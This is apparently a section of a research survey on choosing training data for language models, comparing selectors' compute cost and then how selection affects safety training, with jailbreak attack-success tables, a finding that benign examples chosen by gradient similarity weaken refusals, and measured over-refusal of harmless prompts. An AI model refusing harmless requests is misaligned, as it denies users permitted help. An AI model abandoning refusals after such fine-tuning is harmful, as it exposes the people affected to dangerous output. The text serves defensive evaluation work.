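Most selectors run a model over the whole pool before training starts, so even a gain that is distinguishable from noise may not justify the added computation. A compute-matched comparison gives the selector and its baseline the same total computation, including scoring and selection. The main experiments on preference selection don't make this comparison, but their published settings allow rough estimates of relative computation, which vary widely. BeeS needs about a third as much computation as its full-set baseline, while Selective DPO needs about 4.5 times as much as ordinary DPO.

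### One budget for scoring and training

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, treat selection as a budgeting problem. Given a pool $\mathcal{D}$ and a compute budget $K$, they look for the subset $S$ that produces the best model, subject to

$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K.$$

The sum covers the whole pool, so an example that the selector discards costs as much to score as one that it keeps.

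Researchers usually measure this compute in FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOPs per token to read a text (a forward pass) and $6N$ to train on it. Scoring every example once with a model as large as the one being trained therefore takes about a third as much compute as training on those examples for one epoch.

Yin and Rush compared random selection with four scores. BM25 measures how many words an example shares with examples of the target task. Embed makes a similar comparison with a 220-million-parameter embedding model. The other two are perplexity and LESS, which uses gradients. The table shows how much compute each score takes on their pool of roughly 100 million tokens, as a percentage of the compute for one epoch of training on the full pool. The percentages are calculated from their FLOP estimates. A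 7B model computes perplexity and LESS in every column.

| Score | Training a 7B model | Training a 13B model | Training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 33 | 18 | 3 |
| LESS | 180 | 95 | 17 |

For a 7B model, anyone who can afford LESS can afford to train on the whole pool instead, with computation to spare.

"Compute-Constrained Data Selection" compares selection methods by training more than 600 models and testing them on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. When only training compute was counted, LESS consistently did best, with perplexity the closest competitor. When scoring compute was counted too, BM25 and Embed did better at 7B and 13B, because the better examples found by LESS and perplexity didn't make up for the extra compute needed to score the data. LESS and perplexity overtook them only at 70B, once the subset exceeded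 about 5% of the pool.

Yin and Rush estimate, from curves fitted to the smaller models, that perplexity is worth its compute when the trained model is at least 5 times as large as the scoring model, and LESS when it is 10 times as large. The 70B runs support the estimate for LESS. The estimate for perplexity implies a threshold near 35B, a size they didn't train. They also trained for only one epoch. Training for three epochs on the same subset would triple the training compute and leave the scoring compute unchanged, which would favor the methods that use more compute for scoring.

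The curves have the form

$$P = P_0 + (\bar{P} - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda C / C_{\text{full}}}\right),$$

where $P_0$ is performance before training, $C$ is the total spent on scoring and training, $C_{\text{full}}$ is the cost of training on the whole pool, and $\lambda$ is how efficiently a method turns computation into performance. In the basic version, every method has the same ceiling $\bar{P}$, which is the performance of the full-set model. (They loosened this somewhat when fitting the curves to data.) Selection can then save computation but can never beat the full set, which is what BeeS and Selective DPO are supposed to do. The curves are therefore a better guide to claims about efficiency than to claims about quality.

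### Larger pools and fuller accounts

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* counted compute the same way for much larger subsets, and its results were more favorable to selection. With subsets of hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, RDS+ beat random selection by about two points on average while using less total compute.

The size of the subset explains much of the difference. RDS+ processes all 5.8 million examples once, and training then runs for two epochs on the selected subset. If examples are equally long and the same model is used for scoring and training, the rule of thumb above implies that scoring takes nearly 100 times as much compute as training for a subset of 10,000 examples, three times as much for 326,000, and only about 40% as much for 2.5 million. Selecting and training on 326,000 examples therefore takes as much compute as training on a random subset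 of about 1.3 million. Papers most often advertise efficiency for small subsets, where scoring takes up the largest share of the compute.

A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), reports that the best subset can depend on the training budget, with easier data better for short training and harder or more varied data better for long training. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) also argues that selectors should account for this budget. If this holds for preference pairs, a selector that beats another on a tenth of the pool may lose to it on half, so a comparison at one budget is weak evidence about which selector is better at a different budget.

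Continual pretraining, in which developers extend pretraining on new material, provides a good example of how to report compute. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the compute used at every stage. At its default budget of 4 billion tokens, selection took 76.5 of 184 GPU-hours. With 1 billion selected tokens, the whole pipeline beat a baseline trained on 10 billion tokens without selection. The pipeline used 5.7 times fewer FLOPs but only 3.9 times fewer GPU-hours, so it helps to report both.

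### What the preference selectors cost

The next table estimates the compute used by three preference selectors, based on their published settings. One unit is one pass of ordinary DPO over the whole pool, which takes about $8N$ FLOPs per token because the starting model also runs a forward pass on each pair. The estimates assume 8-billion-parameter target models for BeeS and for the small-margin method of Qi and colleagues, and one training epoch for the latter.

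| Method | Training extra models | Scoring the pool | Final training | Total | Full-set baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS | about 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Selective DPO | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Smallest-margin tenth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Deng and colleagues say that BeeS reduces compute, and the estimate supports this. Most of its compute goes to scoring, which uses an 8B reward model and a 3B model before and after DPO. They didn't report an equal-compute comparison, which would train on a random third of the pool. In the Llama settings, a random third would have to do better than both a random tenth and the full set to match BeeS. That could happen if performance peaks at an intermediate amount of data, but the tuning of BeeS's baseline is a bigger concern than its compute.

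Selective DPO uses the most compute of the three. Each of its six reference models trains on half the pool, for a total of three full passes, and the final run adds half a pass. Training therefore takes 3.5 passes, compared with one for ordinary DPO. Scoring each pair with three reference models and the starting model takes about as much compute as another pass, bringing the total to about 4.5. Gao and colleagues found that using more reference models improved the results and chose six as a compromise. With two, the total would fall to about two passes, twice that of ordinary DPO.

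Reproducing Selective DPO on a 7B model reportedly takes about eight hours of H100 time. Whether this includes the reference models isn't stated, but it probably doesn't. The run times that Deng and colleagues gave for an 8B model come to about 18 A100 GPU-hours per pass. At that rate, the 4.5 passes needed with the reference models included would take about 81 A100 GPU-hours, and an H100 would have to be about ten times as fast as an A100 to finish them in eight hours.

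In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi and colleagues measured the time to score the Skywork dataset, select a tenth of it and train on that tenth. This took 83 minutes, 34% less than the 126 minutes needed to train on the full dataset. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, 83 minutes would also be enough to train on a random two thirds of the dataset, or about 51,000 pairs. The paper does not compare the selected tenth with a random subset of that size.

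A random tenth of the data may be an even harder baseline to beat. Training on it would take only about 13 minutes, and on Skywork it beat training on the full set. Selection took another 70 minutes, mostly for scoring, and its win rate was about one point higher, which could be due to chance.

The 83 minutes also exclude the time needed to make the two scoring models, which Qi and colleagues downloaded. That is reasonable for English chat data, where anyone can download the same models. A developer working in a language or specialty without a suitable pair of models would have to train one, which could easily take longer than the 43 minutes saved.

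### When selection takes longer than training on everything

Active preference learning requires extra compute in every round. Oh and colleagues timed one cycle of generating answers, choosing pairs and updating the model on an H200 GPU. The cycle took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, or 20.2 times as long. Their settings imply about 156 cycles per run, so a random run would take about 23 minutes and an active one nearly eight hours. Random selection could process 20 times as many pairs in those eight hours, if someone could label them.

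For instruction tuning, Diddee and Ippolito converted selection and training times into rental prices for a machine with eight A6000 GPUs. The selection price for AlpaGasus is instead the cost of its calls to a commercial model. All prices are in US dollars, and the selection prices don't include training on the selected subset.

| Dataset | AlpaGasus | Cherry | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
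| Evol | 50 | 427 | 130 | 216 |
| Alpaca | 13 | 111 | 34 | 16 |
| Dolly | 4 | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| FLAN | 21 | 188 | 57 | 29 |

On all four datasets, selecting data with Cherry cost more than training on the full dataset, and the same was true of DEITA on three. Selection with AlpaGasus cost less, but training on 10,000 examples selected from Dolly would add about $3.50 and bring the total above the price of training on the whole dataset. Trying all three selectors on Alpaca before choosing one would cost about ten times as much as full training, and tuning each selector's settings would add to that.

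Part of this overhead comes from slow software. Cherry took 15 minutes to compute losses for 1,000 examples, while three epochs of full training on Alpaca took about 2.3 minutes per 1,000 examples. By the rule of thumb, Cherry's two forward passes should take at most 22% of the compute for those three epochs. DEITA's scoring step took 120 minutes per 1,000 examples with ordinary code, but 2 minutes with vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. Anyone using the released code can expect the overhead reported here, but a better implementation of Cherry could plausibly take less compute than full training.

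### When the extra cost is worth paying

Scores can be reused, which spreads the compute spent on them over many runs. Qi and colleagues argue this for their method, since the scoring models are separate from the model being trained. After the first 70 minutes, each further run on Skywork would take about 13 minutes instead of 126. Reuse strengthens their claim that the method needs less compute than full-set training, but it can't bring the total below that of training on a random tenth, which takes the same 13 minutes per run and needs no scores. BeeS scores can also be reused, because the margins come from models other than the target.

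Reusing scores helps Selective DPO only when developers train the same starting model repeatedly. Computing the scores takes four passes, and each run on the selected half saves half a pass, so the savings offset the scoring compute after eight runs. A search over 12 combinations of settings, like the one Meng and colleagues ran for DPO, would take about 10 passes with selection and 12 without. The scores are less useful for a model of another size, as the test with a 3B scorer showed.

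LESS needs a lot of compute to calculate gradients for a data pool, but it can reuse them, and matching them to a new task takes less than a minute. Yin and Rush tested the effect of this reuse by dividing the compute among several tasks. On MMLU with a 7B model, LESS matched the best methods that use less compute at 10 tasks and beat them at 20. In its most favorable case, IFEval with a 13B model, it matched them at 2 tasks and beat them at 5. A company that builds many specialized models from one pool could therefore justify using LESS, but a team that needs a single 7B model could not.

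The best argument for active preference learning is that it can save money on labels. If people label 64 pairs per cycle at 50 cents each and an H200 rents for $4 an hour (prices chosen only for illustration), active selection adds about 19 cents of computing to a $32 labeling bill, so it pays for itself if it saves even 1% of the labels. On summarization, Muldrew and colleagues matched the results of 512 randomly chosen pairs with 256 actively selected ones, which would save $128 in labeling at these prices.

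This reply holds for active selection only where selection saves labels, which it didn't reliably do in the runs by Oh and colleagues. It doesn't apply to BeeS, Selective DPO or the small-margin method, because their pairs are already labeled.

Quality may also matter more than the extra compute. A company serving a model to millions of people would gladly pay for a few dozen more GPU-hours if the answers improved noticeably. This is a reason to use Selective DPO, whose reported gains are large, and it would be a reason to use LESS or DEITA if a developer's own tests showed a clear benefit. The extra compute isn't justified when a selector does no better than a random subset.

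Even when only quality matters, the baseline should get as much compute as the selection method. The compute that Selective DPO uses for reference models and scoring would be enough for four more full-set DPO runs with different settings. In the BeeS experiments, lowering beta alone raised the full-set score by 6.3 points, so those four runs could improve the baseline substantially.

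## What evidence selection needs before it is used in safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. Published tests suggest that a selected subset can preserve most of the safety gained from a full dataset. But in one experiment, attacks succeeded at least three times as often after training on data from a well-known quality selector as after training on random data. Most of the published tests are also too small to detect changes in rare failures. Before using a selector for safety training, a developer needs evidence that it doesn't raise the rate of harmful answers by more than a margin fixed in advance.

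### Why win rates can hide safety failures

Suppose a model wins 36% of its comparisons, and data selection turns one answer in a hundred into a harmful one. Even if the judge counted all of these as losses, the win rate would fall by only about 0.36 percentage points, which is far too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. Over a million requests, the same change would produce 10,000 more harmful answers.

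Judges of safety data also tend to give one verdict on several qualities. For Anthropic's HH dataset, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response was "more helpful or harmless". Oh and colleagues asked GPT-5 judges to pick a single winner on the same dataset using six criteria, only one of which was harmlessness. A model could win more often on either test by becoming more helpful and less safe.

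Selection can remove the only examples that cover a hazard. If 10 of 60,000 pairs deal with a particular poison, a random 10% sample will omit all ten about 35% of the time, while a selector that gives all ten low scores will omit them every time.

Some pipelines lose the hardest cases before selection starts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) builds safety pairs by sampling several answers to each prompt, and it discards the prompt if none of the answers is safe. Such prompts have no safe answer to mark as chosen, but discarding them removes the cases where the model fails most. If a model answers a prompt safely 10% of the time and the developer samples eight answers, the prompt will be discarded 43% of the time. Having a person or a stronger model write a safe answer would keep the prompt in the data.

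Refusals and harmful answers also need to be measured separately, because a model can look safe by refusing too much. A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, and neither does one that returns empty text, as a Gemma model did in the online DPO experiments. A model can also comply with an unsafe request without giving a harmful answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca and found that it complied with more unsafe requests after five epochs than after one, but a second judge rated fewer of its answers harmful.

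### What selection did to safety scores

Deng and colleagues' win rates on HH are weak evidence about safety. Selection by explicit margin trailed random selection by 2 points, but that is only eight wins on 400 prompts and could easily be chance. BeeS's 6-point lead over random selection is harder to explain by the choice of prompts. But the judge combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so none of these scores shows whether harmful answers became rarer.

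The results for reward models are more favorable. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety prompts for the reward models in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*.

| Dataset | Smallest-margin tenth | Random tenth | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.6 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Skywork | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| RLHFlow | 82.2 | 79.1 | 80.8 |

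The selected tenth came first on all four datasets. Only its lead on Skywork is clearly larger than the error from a limited number of prompts, but four leads in the same direction are encouraging. However, when Qi and colleagues cut the SHP subset from 10% of the data to 5%, safety accuracy fell from 80.6% to 61.8%, a larger drop than in any other section of the benchmark. For a second check, on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, they report only total RewardBench accuracy (70.5% for the selected tenth, 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for the full set).

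Recognizing a safe answer is also different from giving one. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal states could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in every version, including some that complied with most harmful requests.

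The most direct test of selection comes from Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*. They pooled 259,000 safety preference pairs from five datasets and selected 30,000. Their method represents each pair by the difference between the model's hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses. From these differences it computes a list of features $\phi_i$ for each pair, with length $q_i$, and looks for the subset $S$ that maximizes

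$$\log\det(L_S + \varepsilon I), \qquad L_{ij} = q_i q_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The determinant is large when the pairs have strong contrasts that differ from one another, and it shrinks towards zero when two pairs are nearly the same. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with after LoRA training on each subset. AutoDAN and WildJailbreak disguise the requests to get past a model's refusals.

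| Training data | AutoDAN | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.7 | 51.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Random | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| DEITA | 24.4 | 21.0 | 4.0 | 31.5 |
| DOG-DPO | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Selective DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

The quality selector DEITA did much worse than random selection on every test. Selective DPO looks best on three of the four tests, but it also refused 39% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, which a ranking by attack success alone would not have shown.

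DOG-DPO's lead over random selection is clear on AutoDAN, where a 0.2% failure rate means one failure in 520 prompts. On WildJailbreak, DOG-DPO had 7 failures in 200 prompts and random selection had 14, a difference that could be chance. On HarmBench, they had 0 and 1. The paper lists only one training seed, although it dismisses some differences as "within seed noise". It reports no full-set run for this model. On Llama-3.2-3B, the model trained on the full set resisted 97.7% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for DOG-DPO's subset and 81.1% for a random subset.

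The evidence for the concern about coverage is mixed. In one ablation, Zhang, Nian and colleagues selected pairs only for the strength of the contrast, and attack success rose from 10.5% to 25.5% on WildJailbreak and from 2.9% to 21.4% on AutoDAN. But another variant without the diversity term resisted 96.1% of attacks on the 3B model, almost as many as the full method.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

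The choice of data affects safety even when none of the examples is harmful. Cao and colleagues trained seven chat models on 1,600 Alpaca examples, with three seeds each. In all 21 runs, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. Training on math or medical questions had little effect, except that math problems weakened refusals in one model.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers picked 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage. Some selectors trained to improve chat-judge scores might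 favor these formats, which would be a good reason to test refusals even when the selected data have nothing to do with safety.

Filters can also use this effect to protect a model. *DataShield* (2026) removes the 20% of instruction examples that it rates as most likely to weaken refusals. DataShield and the filter from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) preserved safety better than other filters, but the results varied widely between models. In those experiments, training on unfiltered Alpaca had no obvious effect on Llama 3's safety but badly weakened Qwen2.5's. With a different recipe, Cao and colleagues saw harmful compliance in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B rise from 0.7% to at least 34%. A filter's safety record with one model and recipe is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with another.

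### Unstable scores and unreliable judges

Safety scores can vary more between seeds than chat scores do. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26, across three runs with the same model and data. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolly with five seeds, and after four epochs it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed.

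A median range of 5 points among three runs implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. The spread was much smaller where models kept refusing harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.3% to 1.4% of harmful requests in its six runs on math and medical questions.

Automated safety judges add their own errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance on responses to adversarial attacks. The sample was hard because another judge had already flagged every response as harmful. On plain harmful requests, the two judges that Cao and colleagues used agreed on 98.7% of answers, but both could be wrong on some of those answers.

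When harmful answers are rare, even a good judge's flags are often wrong. If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about half of its flags are mistakes. But people can check every flag, since 2,300 answers would produce only about 46. They should also read a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many harmful ones the judge misses.

### How many prompts a rare failure requires

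To detect a rise in the rate of harmful answers from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each model must answer about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

prompts. For a rise from 1% to 2%, this comes to about 2,300 prompts per model. A test with no failures at all also leaves more doubt than one might think. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so zero failures in 300 prompts is still compatible with a true rate near 1%.

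| Rise to detect | Prompts per model | Prompts without a failure needed to rule out the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 30 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 3,000 |

Most safety benchmarks are smaller than this. SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 prompts, enough to reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to about 4%. It has only ten prompts for each of its 44 hazards, and a model that passes all ten for one hazard could still fail 26% of the time on that hazard.

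Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed to detect a difference in failure rates. In the best case, where the new model fails on every prompt the old one failed on and on another 1% of prompts, about 800 prompts are enough. However, adding prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs.

### Testing for non-inferiority

A finding of "no significant difference" is poor evidence of safety, because a small enough test will almost always produce it. If the old and new models each give 3 harmful answers to 300 prompts, their measured rates are identical, but the new model's true rate could still be more than a percentage point higher.

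A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets a margin $\delta$, the largest increase in harmful answers that would be acceptable. The test then assumes that selection is worse by at least that much until the data show otherwise. With measured rates $\hat p_S$ for the selected subset and $\hat p_F$ for the full set, the selected subset passes at the 5% level if

$$\hat p_S - \hat p_F + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_S(1-\hat p_S)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_F(1-\hat p_F)}{n}} < \delta.$$

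Suppose the margin is 1 point and each model answers 1,300 prompts. The full-set model gives 13 harmful answers and the selected-data model gives 15. The left-hand side is 0.82 points, so selection passes. With 3 failures each in 300 prompts, it would be 1.34 points, and selection would fail despite the tie. (With so few failures the formula is approximate, and an exact method is better for a real decision.)

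If both models' true rates of harmful answers are 1%, a margin of 1 point requires about 1,200 prompts per model for 80% power, and a margin of half a point requires about 4,900. A 1-point margin would allow the rate of harmful answers to double from 1% to 2%. The margin should be much smaller for requests about biological weapons than for requests about rude jokes.

Small losses can also add up. If a developer compares each new model only with the one before it, five updates could each stay within a 1-point margin and together add almost 5 points of harm. Comparing every update with the same reference model prevents this.

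The test also has to match the claim. A developer deciding whether to release one trained model can test that model directly, regardless of the spread between seeds. A claim that the selection method is safe also covers future training runs, so it has to be tested across several runs. Showing non-inferiority within 1 point would take more than 100 runs per side if the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, but only a handful if it is 0.4 points.

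### A protocol for testing a selector

Before training, the developer should write down the margin, the test prompts and the main measure of harm. Otherwise it is too easy to choose whichever test the selector happens to pass. The rest of the protocol guards against more specific errors:

1. Give the selected subset, the random subsets and the full set equal tuning budgets. A poorly tuned baseline made some of the BeeS gains look larger, and it does even more damage here because a bad baseline is easy to match.
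2. Train on several random subsets and use several seeds on each side. One lucky draw or run can otherwise decide the result.
3. Count all the computation, including scoring and any extra models. The baseline might have become just as safe with the same budget.
4. Fix the subset size using separate prompts. Qi and colleagues based their recommended size on RewardBench itself, so it may partly fit that benchmark's prompts.
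5. Use a second judge from a different model family, and have people check the disagreements. This exposes gains that come from one judge's habits.
6. Measure general capability and refusals of harmless requests, so that a broken or overcautious model can't pass as a safe one. XSTest's 250 safe prompts can rule out only a rise of about 5 points in over-refusal when the base rate is 16%, so this check also needs a larger set.
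7. Report harmful answers by hazard, along with how many training examples the selector kept for each. An average can hide the loss of a whole topic.
8. Release the indices of the selected examples. Other researchers can then see what the selector removed and retrain on the same subset, even if they can't reproduce the scores.
9. Ask an outside group to rerun the comparison. It may find coding mistakes or table errors that the original team missed. In the *DOG-DPO* paper, for example, Selective DPO has exactly the same utility scores for two different models, which is probably a copying error.

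Testing all 44 SORRY-Bench hazards to the 300-prompt standard would take over 13,000 prompts, and about two of the 44 significance tests would raise a false alarm by chance. A smaller design would run the formal test on the benchmark's four broad domains, with about 1,200 prompts each, and use the individual hazards as a screen, adding prompts for any hazard that looks worse.

### Is this too expensive for large models?

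The training takes a manageable amount of compute for models of moderate size. Suppose a developer tries four settings on UltraFeedback, then makes three final runs for each of the full set, a selected tenth and a random tenth. At about 18 A100 GPU-hours per pass, an 8-billion-parameter model would need roughly 160 GPU-hours, including BeeS-style scoring. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1,400 if compute grows in proportion to size.

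The objection is stronger for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, for much larger datasets and for reinforcement learning, where repeating a run several times may be infeasible. A developer could then gather the evidence in stages. The first is to count how many examples of each hazard survive selection, which requires no training. The developer could then use small models to rule out selectors that do worse than random choice and to find problems with the judges and prompts. Finally, the developer would train one full-scale model on the selected data and test it on thousands of prompts, which takes little compute compared with training. An existing model trained on the full set could serve as the baseline.

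Small-scale tests can't replace that last step. In the *DOG-DPO* experiments, DEITA was about as good as random selection on the 1B and 3B models and far worse on the 8B one. (The 8B model also used LoRA, so size may not be the cause.)

Developers could also keep every safety example and apply selection only to general chat data. This avoids the worst gaps in safety coverage and adds little training data if safety examples make up a small part of the pool. They would still need to test the trained model, since ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals.

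### What reporting rules require

The NeurIPS conference rejects papers that omit its checklist, which covers some of this protocol. In the checklist, the conference asks authors whether they report error bars, which sources of variation the error bars capture, how they chose the training settings, and how much compute each experiment used. It also asks them to disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, needed more compute than the paper reports.

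The checklist's rules are about disclosure, and authors may answer "No" if they give a reason. The instructions list heavy compute requirements as an example of a good reason to omit error bars. Deng and colleagues answered "No" on error bars, as the rules allow. The checklist encourages the release of code and data but doesn't require it, and it has no questions about equal tuning, a second judge or the indices of selected examples. A conference could add these questions for papers on data selection without creating much work for authors.

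AI laboratories usually publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its finished version. Even a thorough system card can't show whether data selection made the model safer unless the laboratory also reports results for a comparable model trained without selection. No shared rule seems to require laboratories to report that comparison.
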